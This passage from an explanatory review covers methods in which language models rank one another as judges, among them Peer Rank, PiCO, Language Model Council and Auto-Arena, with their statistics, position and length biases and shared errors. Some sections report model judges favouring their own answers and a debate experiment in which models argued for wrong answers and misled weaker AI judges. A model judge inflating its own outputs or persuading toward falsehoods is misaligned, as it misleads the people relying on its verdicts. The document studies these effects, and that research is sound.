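| GPT-3.5 and Claude | 57.9% | 67.1% | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4 and a more random GPT-4 | 72.9% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Claude and a more random Claude | 66.4% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 67.1% |

Discussion with a better judge helps a weak judge a lot, but the better judge gains little. GPT-4 gained at most two questions from discussing with Claude. The highest accuracy in the table came from GPT-4 discussing with a copy of itself set to write more randomly, so differences in outlook between two companies' models can't be the main source of the gain. The prompt mattered at least as much. With a generic prompt and the opening model chosen at random, GPT-4 and Claude together reached 68.6%, worse than GPT-4 alone. Adding explicit criteria and a reminder of who was speaking raised their accuracy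 to 74.3%.

Whether a model changed its judgment during a discussion depended on which model it was and whether it spoke first. GPT-4 kept its judgment when its partner disagreed in 174 discussions, Claude in 94 and GPT-3.5 in 76. All three changed their judgments less often when they spoke first. GPT-4 never did so when speaking first, and Claude did so twice, both times to agree with GPT-3.5. The final agreement therefore depends partly on speaking order and on how readily each model changes its judgment. This does little harm if the model that changes less readily is also the better judge, as GPT-4 was here.

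Discussion did reduce one bias, bringing the models' preferences between human and machine answers closer to the experts'. On LFQA questions that compared a human answer with one from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer about 59% of the time. After discussion, GPT-3.5's rate fell from 72% to 62%, Claude's fell from 64% to 60%, and GPT-4's rose from 55.5% to 59%. These are averages, so many individual verdicts may still be wrong.

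### PiCO: fitting the weights to the scores

Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PiCO*, start from the same assumption but find the weights by a search. Fifteen models answer the questions, and five randomly chosen reviewers compare each pair of answers without seeing which models wrote them. Each reviewer s has a weight w_s between 0 and 1. In the basic version, a model's score G is the sum of the weights behind its wins:

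G_j = Σ w_s, over all verdicts in which reviewer s preferred j's answer

choose w to maximise the Pearson correlation between w and G

PiCO starts with random weights and adjusts them until models with high scores also have high weights. It then removes the lowest-scoring model from the reviewers and fits the weights again, repeating this until nine of the fifteen have been removed. Those nine models stay in the ranking.

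Once Peer Rank converges, it already satisfies this objective perfectly, because its last step makes every weight a straight-line function of the score, so the Pearson correlation between them is 1. In the invented example, the weights 0.60, 0.40 and 0 lie on a straight line against the scores 0.74, 0.56 and 0.20. PiCO's advantage must therefore come from its other parts, such as how it calculates scores and removes weak reviewers.

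The human ranking came from 33,000 Arena conversations held between April and June 2023. GPT-3.5 was the strongest model in the pool, and most of the others were small open models. The questions came from Arena, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. Each cell gives Spearman's rho, then Kendall's tau, with the human ranking. PRE weights reviewers by their results on a qualifying exam that people mark.

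| Method | Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.76, 0.58 | 0.73, 0.56 | 0.80, 0.62 |
| Peer Rank | 0.84, 0.68 | 0.86, 0.68 | 0.81, 0.64 |
| PRE | 0.86, 0.71 | 0.86, 0.68 | 0.83, 0.64 |
| Claude 3 as only judge | 0.90, 0.76 | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.79, 0.64 |
| PiCO | 0.90, 0.77 | 0.89, 0.72 | 0.84, 0.68 |

Fifteen models make 105 pairs. On Arena questions, PiCO's tau of 0.77 means that it put 12 of those pairs in the wrong order, compared with 17 for Peer Rank and 22 for the majority vote. Rankings by two standard tests, MMLU (multiple choice) and GSM8K (school mathematics), had Spearman correlations of only 0.53 and 0.32 with the human ranking.

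Ning and colleagues tested the assumption by weighting reviewers in the order of the human ranking, which a real application would not have. On Arena questions, this gave a Spearman correlation of 0.82, against 0.80 for equal weights and 0.72 for weights in reverse order. The order of these results supports the assumption, but the gain over equal weights is tiny. An earlier version of *PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counted 23 pairs of models in the wrong order, against 24 with equal weights.

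Many of the reviewers were poor judges. As the only judge on Arena questions, the average model put 39 of the 105 pairs in the wrong order, and Alpaca-13B got 73 wrong. A random order would get 52.5 wrong on average. Ning and colleagues found that PiCO and PRE both improved as they removed reviewers, though removing more than nine made PiCO worse. A pool with so many poor judges is easy to improve by weighting. Today's judges are mostly competent, and their remaining errors are more likely to be shared.

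### A right consensus and a shared mistake

In PiCO's experiments, the reviewers seem to have shared the mistake of underrating GPT-3.5. It was the best single judge on all three sets of questions, putting 12 pairs in the wrong order on MT-Bench, 11 on Arena and 16 on AlpacaEval, slightly fewer than PiCO did with its whole panel. Ning and colleagues also call it the most capable model in the pool. Yet on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, PiCO, Peer Rank and PRE all ranked it fifth as a contestant, behind WizardLM-13B, Guanaco-33B and two Vicuna models. If GPT-3.5 really was the best, the reviewers also reduced the influence of the judge most likely to correct them, because PiCO ties weights to scores.

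Weighting cannot correct an error that every reviewer makes. Walsh proves that if all reviewers give a contestant the same grade, the contestant gets that grade whatever the weights are. He lists this as a virtue of the method, but it is one only if the reviewers are right.

The invented example shows the same difficulty when one reviewer dissents. A and B both give C a win rate of 0.20, and C loses its vote. C may write bad answers, or it may write the best answers while A and B both prefer long, confident ones. The table of win rates is identical in both cases, so the calculation gives the same result.

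Sometimes two opposite rankings are equally consistent. Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, grade one another. A and B both give A and B win rates of 0.80 and C and D win rates of 0.20, while C and D do the reverse. If A and B together start with 51% of the weight, they score 0.506 each and C and D score 0.494, so the rescaling gives A and B all the weight and the process settles there. If C and D start with 51%, they end up with all the weight instead. Ning and colleagues reran PiCO 1,000 times with different random starts and found that it settled stably, so their models apparently did not split like this, although a stable ranking can still be wrong.

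Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the general result for judges that give numerical scores. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If we raise the assumed quality of an answer by any amount and lower every judge's assumed error by the same amount, the scores stay the same. Scores alone therefore can't distinguish a good answer from one that all the judges overrate. Telling them apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions, even with later statistical methods that estimate each judge's reliability.

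Checking for contradictions helps only a little in finding errors that models share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error that can be detected without an answer key. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. Among 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

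How often models share mistakes depends on the task. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel almost never agreed on the same wrong answer in competition mathematics, where wrong answers vary widely, but did so on 3% of GPQA's graduate science questions. Consensus is good evidence that an answer is right when there are many ways to be wrong. A pairwise verdict without ties has only one wrong answer, so any two judges who are wrong about the same pair agree with each other.

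*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much shared wrong answers weaken this kind of ranking. Its method takes three models at a time, has each rank the other two by how closely their answers match its own, and identifies as worst the model that both others rank lower. If the better two models are right on 90% and 80% of questions and no models share wrong answers, the method is guaranteed to identify the worst model when that model is right on less than 70%. If two models can share a wrong answer on 20% of questions, the guarantee holds only below 50%. These thresholds are for the worst case, and the method often works when the worst model's accuracy is above them.

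Judges do share errors in practice. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared three models that classified why pupils went wrong in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78 and with the human consensus at only 0.52 to 0.60. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Still, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that agreement predicted correctness in every setting tested, with Spearman correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

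Outside evidence about the reviewers can help, at least among students. *Improving essay peer grading accuracy in MOOCs using personalized weights* (2024) tried Walsh's method on essays in an online course, and it did about as well as a plain average of the grades. Weights based on tests that followed the instructor's criteria did much better. PRE's exam is the nearest equivalent for language models. It did slightly worse than PiCO, possibly because the pool had so many poor judges that either method could find the ones to ignore.

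## A council of twenty models on emotional dilemmas

In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and Cercas Curry (2024) had twenty models advise people with personal dilemmas, such as how to win back a friend after a bitter quarrel, and then judge each other's advice. People often disagree about such dilemmas. The council gives every model an equal vote, whereas Peer Rank and PiCO give more weight to reviewers whose own answers do well.

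### How the council worked

The models came from eight companies and ranged from GPT-4o, which ranked first on Arena at the time, to the small Llama 3 8B. The dilemmas started as one-line scenarios from EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence. Each model expanded five scenarios into first-person stories of 250 to 350 words, so no single model's style shaped the whole test. Every model then answered all 100 dilemmas, using at most 250 words for each.

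Zhao and colleagues compared each model only with a reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B, which took 19 comparisons per dilemma instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. Each of the twenty judges saw every comparison in both answer orders, for a total of 76,000 judgments across all dilemmas. Judges had to call one answer slightly or much better and could not declare a tie. A verdict of "much better" counted as three wins. If a judge favored different answers in the two orders, the result counted as a tie.

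The average judge picked the same answer in both orders of presentation only 49.2% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. Position bias explains much of this inconsistency. Qwen-1.5-32B chose whichever answer came first in 75.5% of cases, and the larger Qwen-1.5-72B chose whichever came second in 72.7%.

With a single reference model, a model's Bradley–Terry score is equivalent to its expected win rate against that reference. Qwen-1.5-110B came first with 65.6 and GPT-4o second with 59.2. These scores imply that Qwen would beat GPT-4o about 57% of the time, although no judge compared their answers directly.

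### Three ways of pooling the votes

Zhao and colleagues pooled the judges' votes in three ways. Majority voting takes the most common of the four verdicts on each comparison. Mean pooling converts the verdicts to numbers (2, 1, −1 and −2) and rounds the average. The third method, "no aggregation", puts every judgment into the Bradley–Terry calculation as a separate vote.

The methods can give different results. Suppose eight judges call answer A slightly better, five call B slightly better and seven call B much better. The most common verdict is "A slightly better", even though twelve of the twenty judges prefer B. The average is −0.55, which rounds to "B slightly better". With no aggregation, A gets 8 wins and B gets 5 + 3 × 7 = 26.

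Zhao and colleagues compared the methods by separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this measure for Arena-Hard, an automatic test built from difficult Arena prompts. The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the judgments, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores each time. The last column of the table shows the gap in points between the highest and lowest scores.

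| Judge or method | Separability | Same verdict in both orders | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single judge | 53.3% | 49.2% | 56.0 |
| Mistral Large, the best single judge | 73.7% | 72.5% | 78.8 |
| Council, majority vote | 73.7% | 75.3% | 77.0 |
| Council, mean pooling | 74.7% | 68.5% | 60.3 |
| Council, no aggregation | 90.5% | 52.3% | 54.0 |

The council separated 140 of the 190 pairs that twenty models make by majority vote, and 172 when it kept all judgments. The majority vote separated no more pairs than Mistral Large did alone.

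High separability doesn't show that a ranking is right, because a judge with a consistent bias also separates models well. Separability can also be low when the ranking is good. On a set of 20 models, Li, Chiang and colleagues found that MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of pairs and Arena-Hard 87.4%, but their Spearman correlations with Arena were similar, at 0.90 and 0.93.

### How much of the 90.5% comes from more data

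The whole gain from 73.7% to 90.5% comes from narrower confidence intervals. The scores are closer together without aggregation than under majority voting, with a range of 54 points instead of 77. The intervals shrink because each model has 4,000 votes (100 dilemmas, two orders, twenty judges) instead of 200. For a model that wins half its contests, 4,000 independent votes would give a margin of error of about ±1.5 points, and most of the published margins are close to that.

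But the votes aren't independent, since forty of them concern the same two answers to the same dilemma. If someone copied each of Mistral Large's verdicts twenty times, this method would shrink the margins by a factor of √20, about 4.5, without adding any information. The council's judges are not copies of each other, so its true margins lie somewhere between those for 100 dilemmas and those for 4,000 independent votes. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

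1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of votes per dilemma and r is the correlation between them. With 40 votes and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 4.9 times as large, and the 1.5-point margin becomes 3.3 points. Many models in the middle of the table are closer together than that.

A safer method is to resample whole dilemmas, each with all its judgments. *TerraBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with data about the Earth, resamples its test items this way and compares two models by their differences on the same items. Zhao and colleagues' published figures don't show what the council's separability would be under this method. Adding new questions is also better than collecting more judgments on the same ones. In *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a test of reasoning about tables, separability ranged from 38% to just over 71% on single datasets and reached 79% when all of them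 were combined.

The number of votes doesn't fully explain how many pairs a council can separate. With all votes kept, a council of the four models that ranked highest on Arena separated about 79% of pairs, while a larger council of small models separated only about 71%. When Zhao and colleagues discarded every verdict that changed with the order of the answers, the small models' council lost most of its votes, but its figure rose to 81%.

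### People judging the same dilemmas

Zhao and colleagues also asked people to choose between the models' answers. They recruited 142 participants through Prolific, a site for paid research studies, and kept the 102 who passed checks for attention and self-consistency. These participants gave 1,343 ratings of answers from nine of the twenty models. The ratings covered only 120 comparisons, or about eleven ratings each. Qwen-1.5-32B was again the reference, so each of the other eight models had about 15 comparisons if they were spread evenly.

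Two people agreed on a comparison 51.9% of the time. If a slight and a strong preference for the same answer count as agreement, which seems likely from the council's other figures, random guessing would give 50%. The result also matches the 52% from the earlier example of voters who split 60–40. Individual council judges matched people 52.2% of the time, and the council's majority matched them 54.2%. With so few ratings, these differences are within the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the council agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is not very well on this task.

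The council and the human voters agreed far more on the ranking of the nine models than on single votes. Their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 and the same best and worst models. Arena's ranking of the same models had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human ranking. These numbers are rough because there are only nine models. The 95% confidence interval for the council's correlation runs from about 0.65 to 0.98, and a correlation below 0.70 could be chance.

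This agreement may not have required a council. DBRX Instruct, a model from Databricks, reached 0.917 as the only judge. Spearman correlations for nine models without ties move in steps of 1/60, so the council's 0.92 must also be 0.917. There was little reason to pick DBRX in advance, since it had slightly below-average separability, came tenth as a contestant and had one of the two lowest Arena ratings in the group. The best argument for the council is that it matched DBRX without anyone having to know which judge to choose.

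The comparison with Arena is also weak evidence about the judges, because the council and the human participants read the same answers to the same dilemmas, while Arena's voters ask about any topic. Zhao and colleagues tried to narrow this difference. They had a small Llama model search 33,000 Arena prompts, and it flagged 2,680 that might test emotional intelligence. They then had the nine models answer 100 of these and GPT-4o mini judge the answers. The correlation rose only from 0.48 to 0.52. They suggest that their task may be so narrow that only a test on the same task can predict how people rank models on it.

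### The reference model and Qwen's first place

Qwen-1.5-110B was twentieth on Arena at the time, far behind GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it benefited because the reference was a smaller model from the same family. If the two models write similar advice and the larger one writes it a little better, judges may prefer its answer more reliably than they would prefer an equally good answer in another style.

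The evidence is mixed on whether Qwen-1.5-110B benefited from belonging to the same family as the reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B. Qwen-1.5-72B is also in that family and is more than twice the size of the reference, but it scored only 48.7, slightly below the reference's 50. Fifteen of the twenty judges gave Qwen-1.5-110B their highest score, so its top result didn't depend on just a few of them. Human participants also put it in their top three, but they too compared it with Qwen-1.5-32B, so their votes can't rule out a family advantage. A second run with a reference from another company would test for that advantage directly.

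Zhao and colleagues chose the reference model after a trial on 5% of the data. They first tried an older version of GPT-4, but its short answers lost so often that the leading models all had similarly high scores. Qwen-1.5-32B ranked near the middle and separated the others better.

A later study, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), supports this choice. The researchers used each of 22 models in turn as the reference on 750 Arena-Hard prompts. They also had five judges compare every pair of models, to check each single-reference ranking against the full ranking. References from the middle of the ranking worked best. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.96 when Gemma 3 27B was the reference and 0.82 when the reference was o3, the strongest model.

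A reference model distinguishes two models only on prompts where they get different verdicts against it. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't be used to rank the losers. Even with the most informative reference, the average pair of models got the same verdict on 39% of prompts. Changing the reference moved the correlation with Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. By comparison, the correlations of the best and worst judges differed by 0.18 when they compared all pairs.

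Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a single judge needs to tell two models apart. If one model wins 70% of the prompts on which the two get different verdicts, 61 to 83 prompts are enough. At 55%, it takes 1,012 to 1,372. The council's 100 dilemmas are therefore enough to separate two models when the gap is wide but not when it is narrow, unless twenty judges' verdicts on one dilemma are as informative as one judge's verdicts on twenty. The study did not test whether judges favor models from their own family.

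### Gemini's short answers

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the second-highest Arena rating of the twenty models but came last in the council's ranking, winning only 11.6% of the time. Its answers averaged 115 words, less than half the limit. The top 14 models each averaged more than 220 words, and the bottom four fewer than 200. The prompt set only a maximum length, so Gemini stayed within the limit, although Zhao and colleagues describe the losers as ignoring it.

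Answer length alone accounts for about 54% of the variation in the council's scores. Without the bottom four models, the figure drops to 12.5%, so judges mainly penalized answers that were much shorter than the rest. This may not be bias, since a short answer has less room for specific advice. In their written explanations, the judges most often praised answers for being "more actionable". Human participants also valued practical steps, ticking "actionable" for 55.1% of winning answers and "concise" for only 15.9%. Longer answers also tend to win votes on Arena, but most questions there are not about personal troubles, and Gemini's answers had no 250-word limit.

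### Votes for oneself

Twelve of the twenty models gave their own answers a higher win rate than the whole council did, six gave them a lower one and two showed no difference. Llama 3 8B had the largest gap in its own favor, at 21 percentage points, while Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large rated their own answers 8 and 7 points lower than the council did. Because each judge has only a twentieth of the votes, Llama's 21-point gap raised its final score by only about one point. Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking barely changed when they removed every model's votes on its own answers.

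### Whether good contestants are good judges

The council's results suggest that stronger models are not better judges, contrary to what Peer Rank assumes. The correlation between a model's score as a contestant and its separability as a judge (the share of model pairs it could tell apart) was −0.04. Mistral Large came fifteenth as a contestant and had the highest separability of any judge, while Gemini 1.0 Pro came fourth and separated only 30.5% of pairs. Separability correlated much more strongly with consistency when the answers were swapped (0.74). It is an imperfect measure of judging skill, though, since DBRX had mediocre separability and still reproduced the human ranking as well as the council did.

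Two studies that measured the accuracy of judges found a strong link between how well models judge and how well they answer. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their answers and by their skill as judges. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard and 0.84 on AlpacaEval. These figures exclude the comparisons, more than half of the total, on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Including them lowers the correlations to 0.79 and 0.74. Both rankings also used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, so a model that shares its preferences would do well in both.

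Liu and colleagues then ranked 23 models only by how well they judged, ignoring the models' own replies to users. This ranking correlated with Arena's at 0.86 when GPT-4o's verdicts were treated as correct, and at 0.89 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were. Arena's votes come from people, so a shared taste with GPT-4o can't fully explain the correlation.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers so that grading would not depend on taste. Across 11 models, accuracy in answering correlated with accuracy in judging (Pearson's r = 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming). Part of this correlation comes from the test's design. Each judge compared its own answer with a rival's on questions where exactly one was right, so a judge that always chose its own answer would score higher the better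 it was at answering.

A model can also be better at some parts of judging than others. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on spotting different kinds of flaws in an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model overall, was the worst at noticing omissions, while GPT-4o mini, the weakest overall, tied for first. With 50 items per type of flaw, the differences were close to the margin of error, but the pattern appeared with flawed answers from two different models.

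Skill at answering is thus a better guide to judging when questions have right answers than on matters of taste.

### Adding judges

To find out how many judges a council needs, Zhao and colleagues simulated juries of different sizes. For each size, they drew 100 random juries from the twenty judges, ranked the models by majority vote and measured how much each model's rank varied from jury to jury. Larger juries gave steadier rankings, but the improvement leveled off at about twelve judges.

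Some of that leveling off is inevitable, because larger juries drawn from the same twenty models share more members. Two random juries of twelve have seven members in common on average, and only one jury of twenty is possible. The simulation shows how closely a smaller jury reproduces the full council's ranking, which may itself be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also added judges that voted at random, which affected large juries less than small ones. They call these judges adversarial, but judges that all favoured the same model would do more harm.

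## Auto-Arena: models question each other and a committee decides

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the council's, uses self-play battles, in which models challenge and answer each other before a judge decides which did better. In the council, neither model saw what the other had written. Language models fill every role in Auto-Arena. One writes the questions, two compete, and a committee of five picks the winner.

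### How a battle works

The examiner, which can be any capable model, writes difficult questions of the kind a user might ask, in the same eight categories as MT-Bench. Models are less likely to have memorised new questions. A web search found word-for-word matches for 2% of a sample of the examiner's questions, compared with 42% for MMLU. The examiner also competes in the tournament, though its instructions don't mention this. GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Haiku in 80% of battles over mathematics questions it had written itself, and in 77% over questions Haiku had written. Writing the questions therefore gave little advantage, at least between two models this far apart in ability.

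Each battle has three rounds:

1. Model A answers the question. Model B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question, which A answers.
2. The models swap roles. B answers the original question, A criticises and asks a follow-up, and B answers it.
3. A criticises B's earlier answers and asks another question. B answers, then criticises A and asks a question of its own. A answers, and the battle ends.

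Each model answers three times and attacks twice. The system cuts off answers at 300 words, or 400 for writing, roleplay, coding and humanities questions, which limits the effect of length bias. Both models see the whole exchange except for each other's private notes. The model that goes second reads and criticises the other's answer before writing its own, so Zhao and colleagues choose the order at random.

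The judges are the five highest-ranked models at that point in the tournament, leaving out the two contestants and any model from the same family as either. With nine models in the tournament, at most seven are eligible, so the committee includes some mediocre judges. For mathematics, coding and reasoning, the best judge first writes a reference answer. Each judge reads the battle and votes for A, B or a tie. The judges then read each other's verdicts and vote again, and the majority decides.

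Models compete in a Swiss-style tournament, a format borrowed from chess, in which players face others of similar rank and never meet the same opponent twice. Each model plays log₂(n) opponents, rounded up, where n is the number of models. With nine models, each plays four opponents, so the tournament uses at most 18 of the 36 possible pairings. Each pairing consists of 40 battles. Judges find closely matched models hardest to compare, but the order of those models is also most in doubt. MMLU scores set the starting order. After each set of pairings, a Bradley–Terry calculation turns the results into Elo ratings, which determine the next opponents and judges.

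The nine-model tournament cost about $45. Based on the published token counts, judging accounts for 78% of the text the models read, because five judges read every battle twice.

### How well the ranking matches Arena's

The published study ranked nine models and then added six newer ones. The table shows each method's Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking for English prompts.

| Method | Nine models | Fifteen models |
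|---|---|---|
| Auto-Arena | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Auto-Arena without discussion | 0.883 | |
| Auto-Arena without battles | 0.867 | |
| Arena-Hard | 0.857 | 0.454 |
| MT-Bench | 0.829 | 0.887 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 0.821 | 0.763 |
| MMLU | 0.564 | 0.462 |
| GPQA | 0.368 | 0.629 |

The rival benchmarks' figures don't all seem to cover the same models. With nine models and no ties, each figure would be a multiple of 1/60, but those for MT-Bench and AlpacaEval aren't. They fit six and seven models, presumably the ones with published scores. Arena-Hard's fall to 0.454 is also odd, given that Li, Chiang and colleagues found 0.93 on 20 models. Missing or mismatched scores seem a more likely cause than a sudden failure of the benchmark.

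On fifteen models, Auto-Arena scores 0.921 and MT-Bench, the next best method, scores 0.887. The 95% confidence interval for Auto-Arena's score runs from about 0.77 to 0.97, so its lead could be chance.

The gains from battles and discussion are small too. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect list of nine lowers the correlation by 0.017, so the battles' gain of 0.050 equals the effect of three such swaps, and the discussion's gain of 0.033 equals the effect of two.

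### What the preprint's percentages measure

An earlier preprint by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rated 17 models instead of 15. Four of them were Chinese models that Arena didn't list, so the comparison with human votes covers only 13. The preprint gives an accuracy of 92.3% for that ranking, which corresponds to 72 of the 78 pairs being in the right order. It also reports three gains, each measured on a different scale.

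| Reported gain | What it measures | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | Rank correlation with Arena: best other benchmark, then Auto-Arena | 90.3%, 94.5% | 85.7%, 91.7% (nine models) |
| 46.4% | Rank correlation with Arena: without battles, then with them | 50.0%, 96.4% (seven models) | 86.7%, 91.7% (nine models) |
| 20% | How often two judges give the same verdict: before discussion, then after | 48%, 68% | 53%, 64% |

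All three figures are differences in percentage points, not shares of battles won or of human votes matched. The first should apparently be 4.2, according to the preprint's own table.

The gain from battles shrank from 46.4 points in the preprint to 5 points in the published version. The preprint's correlation of 0.50 without battles came from only seven models, so it could easily be chance, and its confidence interval includes the later 0.867. The preprint's large gain probably came more from an unlucky result without battles than from the battles.

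### Exposing gaps or rewarding debaters

Two answers can look equally good even when one model understands the subject much better than the other. In one battle, the question was how many ways there are to arrange the letters of LETTER. E and T each appear twice, so the answer is 6!/(2! × 2!) = 180. Yi-34B miscounted the repeated letters and got the factorials wrong. Claude 3 Haiku pointed out both mistakes and asked about BANANA, which needs the same method. Yi got the factorials wrong again, which makes it less likely that its first failure was a slip.

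Follow-up questions can also make it easier to tell two models apart. Suppose A answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly, B answers 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Only A is right on 18% of questions and only B on 8%. On the other 74%, both are right or both are wrong. If well-aimed follow-ups lower their success rates to 80% and 50%, only A is right on 40% and only B on 10%, so half the questions separate the two.

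But a battle can also hide a gap between two models. In a roleplay question, Command R+ answered in character while Claude 3 Haiku answered plainly. Haiku then adopted its opponent's style in the later rounds without being told to. An Arena voter would have seen Haiku's plain answer but not the later imitation.

One objection is that battles reward skill at debating, which is not what most people want from an assistant. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo both answered a question about infinite series correctly, and judges who saw only those answers called it a tie. After the battle they preferred GPT-4 Turbo, which had explained the theory more fully. The verdict would be the same whether GPT-4 Turbo understood the mathematics better or only argued better.

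To separate the two, an experimenter can make a capable model defend a false answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, with one copy always defending a wrong answer. The effect of the debate depended on the judge. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

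The models in Auto-Arena differ in ability, and the better debater is often the better assistant as well. Adding the battles slightly raised the correlation with Arena, when it should have lowered it if battles mostly rewarded a skill that Arena's voters don't care about. Debating skill therefore did little to distort the ranking of these nine models. It could matter more between two closely matched models if one had been trained in persuasion.

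### Agreement after discussion

Discussion raised the chance that two judges agree from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% that Zhao and colleagues quote for human raters on MT-Bench. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of better judgment, but agreement also rises when judges give in. Suppose three judges prefer A and two prefer B. Of the ten pairs of judges, four agree. If the two dissenters switch, all ten pairs agree, but the committee's verdict doesn't change.

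Cohen's kappa between judges rose from 0.16 to 0.27. Combined with the raw agreement rates, this implies that the agreement expected by chance rose from about 44% to 51%. More than half of the 11-point gain in raw agreement would then come from judges using the same few verdicts more often, perhaps because they called fewer ties.

Carro and colleagues could check accuracy because their questions had right answers. They tried panels of three to seven model judges, with deliberation and with several kinds of voting, and no method significantly improved the group's accuracy. When the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than they switched to one, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed on panels of different models, which is encouraging for Auto-Arena, whose committees usually include models from different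 companies.

Discussion can also make judges less stable. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired a judge with a critic whose instructions encouraged it to disagree. When judging alone, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same verdict 77% of the time after the order of the answers was swapped. This fell to 59% after one round with DeepSeek-V3 as critic and recovered only to 62% after two more. Ma and colleagues call this an amplified bias, although their measure also counts random changes in verdict. A "meta-judge" that read several independent verdicts before writing its own was more stable. Auto-Arena's discussion falls between these designs because its judges first vote independently but can then influence each other, as in the two-reviewer discussions that Li and colleagues ran.

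Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, even if they never discuss their verdicts. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had models predict the results of A/B tests, in which companies try two versions of a product on real users. Agreement between judges that differed in model or prompt, measured by kappa, was three to four times as high as their agreement with the actual results. So the rise in agreement after Auto-Arena's discussions does not show that the discussions improve accuracy. The only evidence that they do is the gain in correlation with Arena, which amounts to two swaps of adjacent models in the ranking.

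### Challenges that a program can mark

Some newer systems keep the contest but replace the committee with a program. Models set each other tasks with checkable answers, and the program decides whether each answer is right, so its length, position and eloquence don't affect the result. These contests can't cover advice, style or anything else without a right answer, and they still need a way to make sure that each question is fair.

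*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) uses puzzles written as short Python programs. A puzzle might ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The program returns "true" if it receives numbers that fit, such as 83 and 97. The proposer must supply a solution, and if it fails, the opponent scores a point. If it works and the opponent can't solve the puzzle, the proposer scores a point. If both succeed, nobody scores.

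Eighteen models competed in 918 duels of 14 turns each. Models failed to solve 28.2% of the puzzles they proposed, and their opponents solved another 55.6%, so only about one puzzle in six earned its proposer a point. They did no better on puzzles written by other models from the same company. The ranking's Spearman correlation with two other reasoning tests was 0.84 for ARC-AGI, which tests abstract reasoning, and 0.69 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Neither correlation measures agreement with human votes.

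A proposer in this game can start from the answer, so its puzzle can defeat an opponent that reasons just as well as the proposer. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. The strongest proposers favoured puzzles based on codes and ciphers. Still, for 95% of the valid puzzles, either the opponent found a solution or the proposer found one again without its notes.

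MathQuiz, one of the games in *ZeroSumEval* by Khan, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), closes this loophole. The system picks a random number, and the "teacher" model writes a question with that number as its answer. Before the "student" model gets a turn, the teacher has to solve its own question with the number hidden. Given 439, Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the first prime over 400 that is one more than a multiple of 6 and five more than a multiple of 7. Llama 3.1 405B failed to find it in several attempts. Across the 13 models, however, students answered wrongly in fewer than 10% of games, so the results give little evidence of which student is better.

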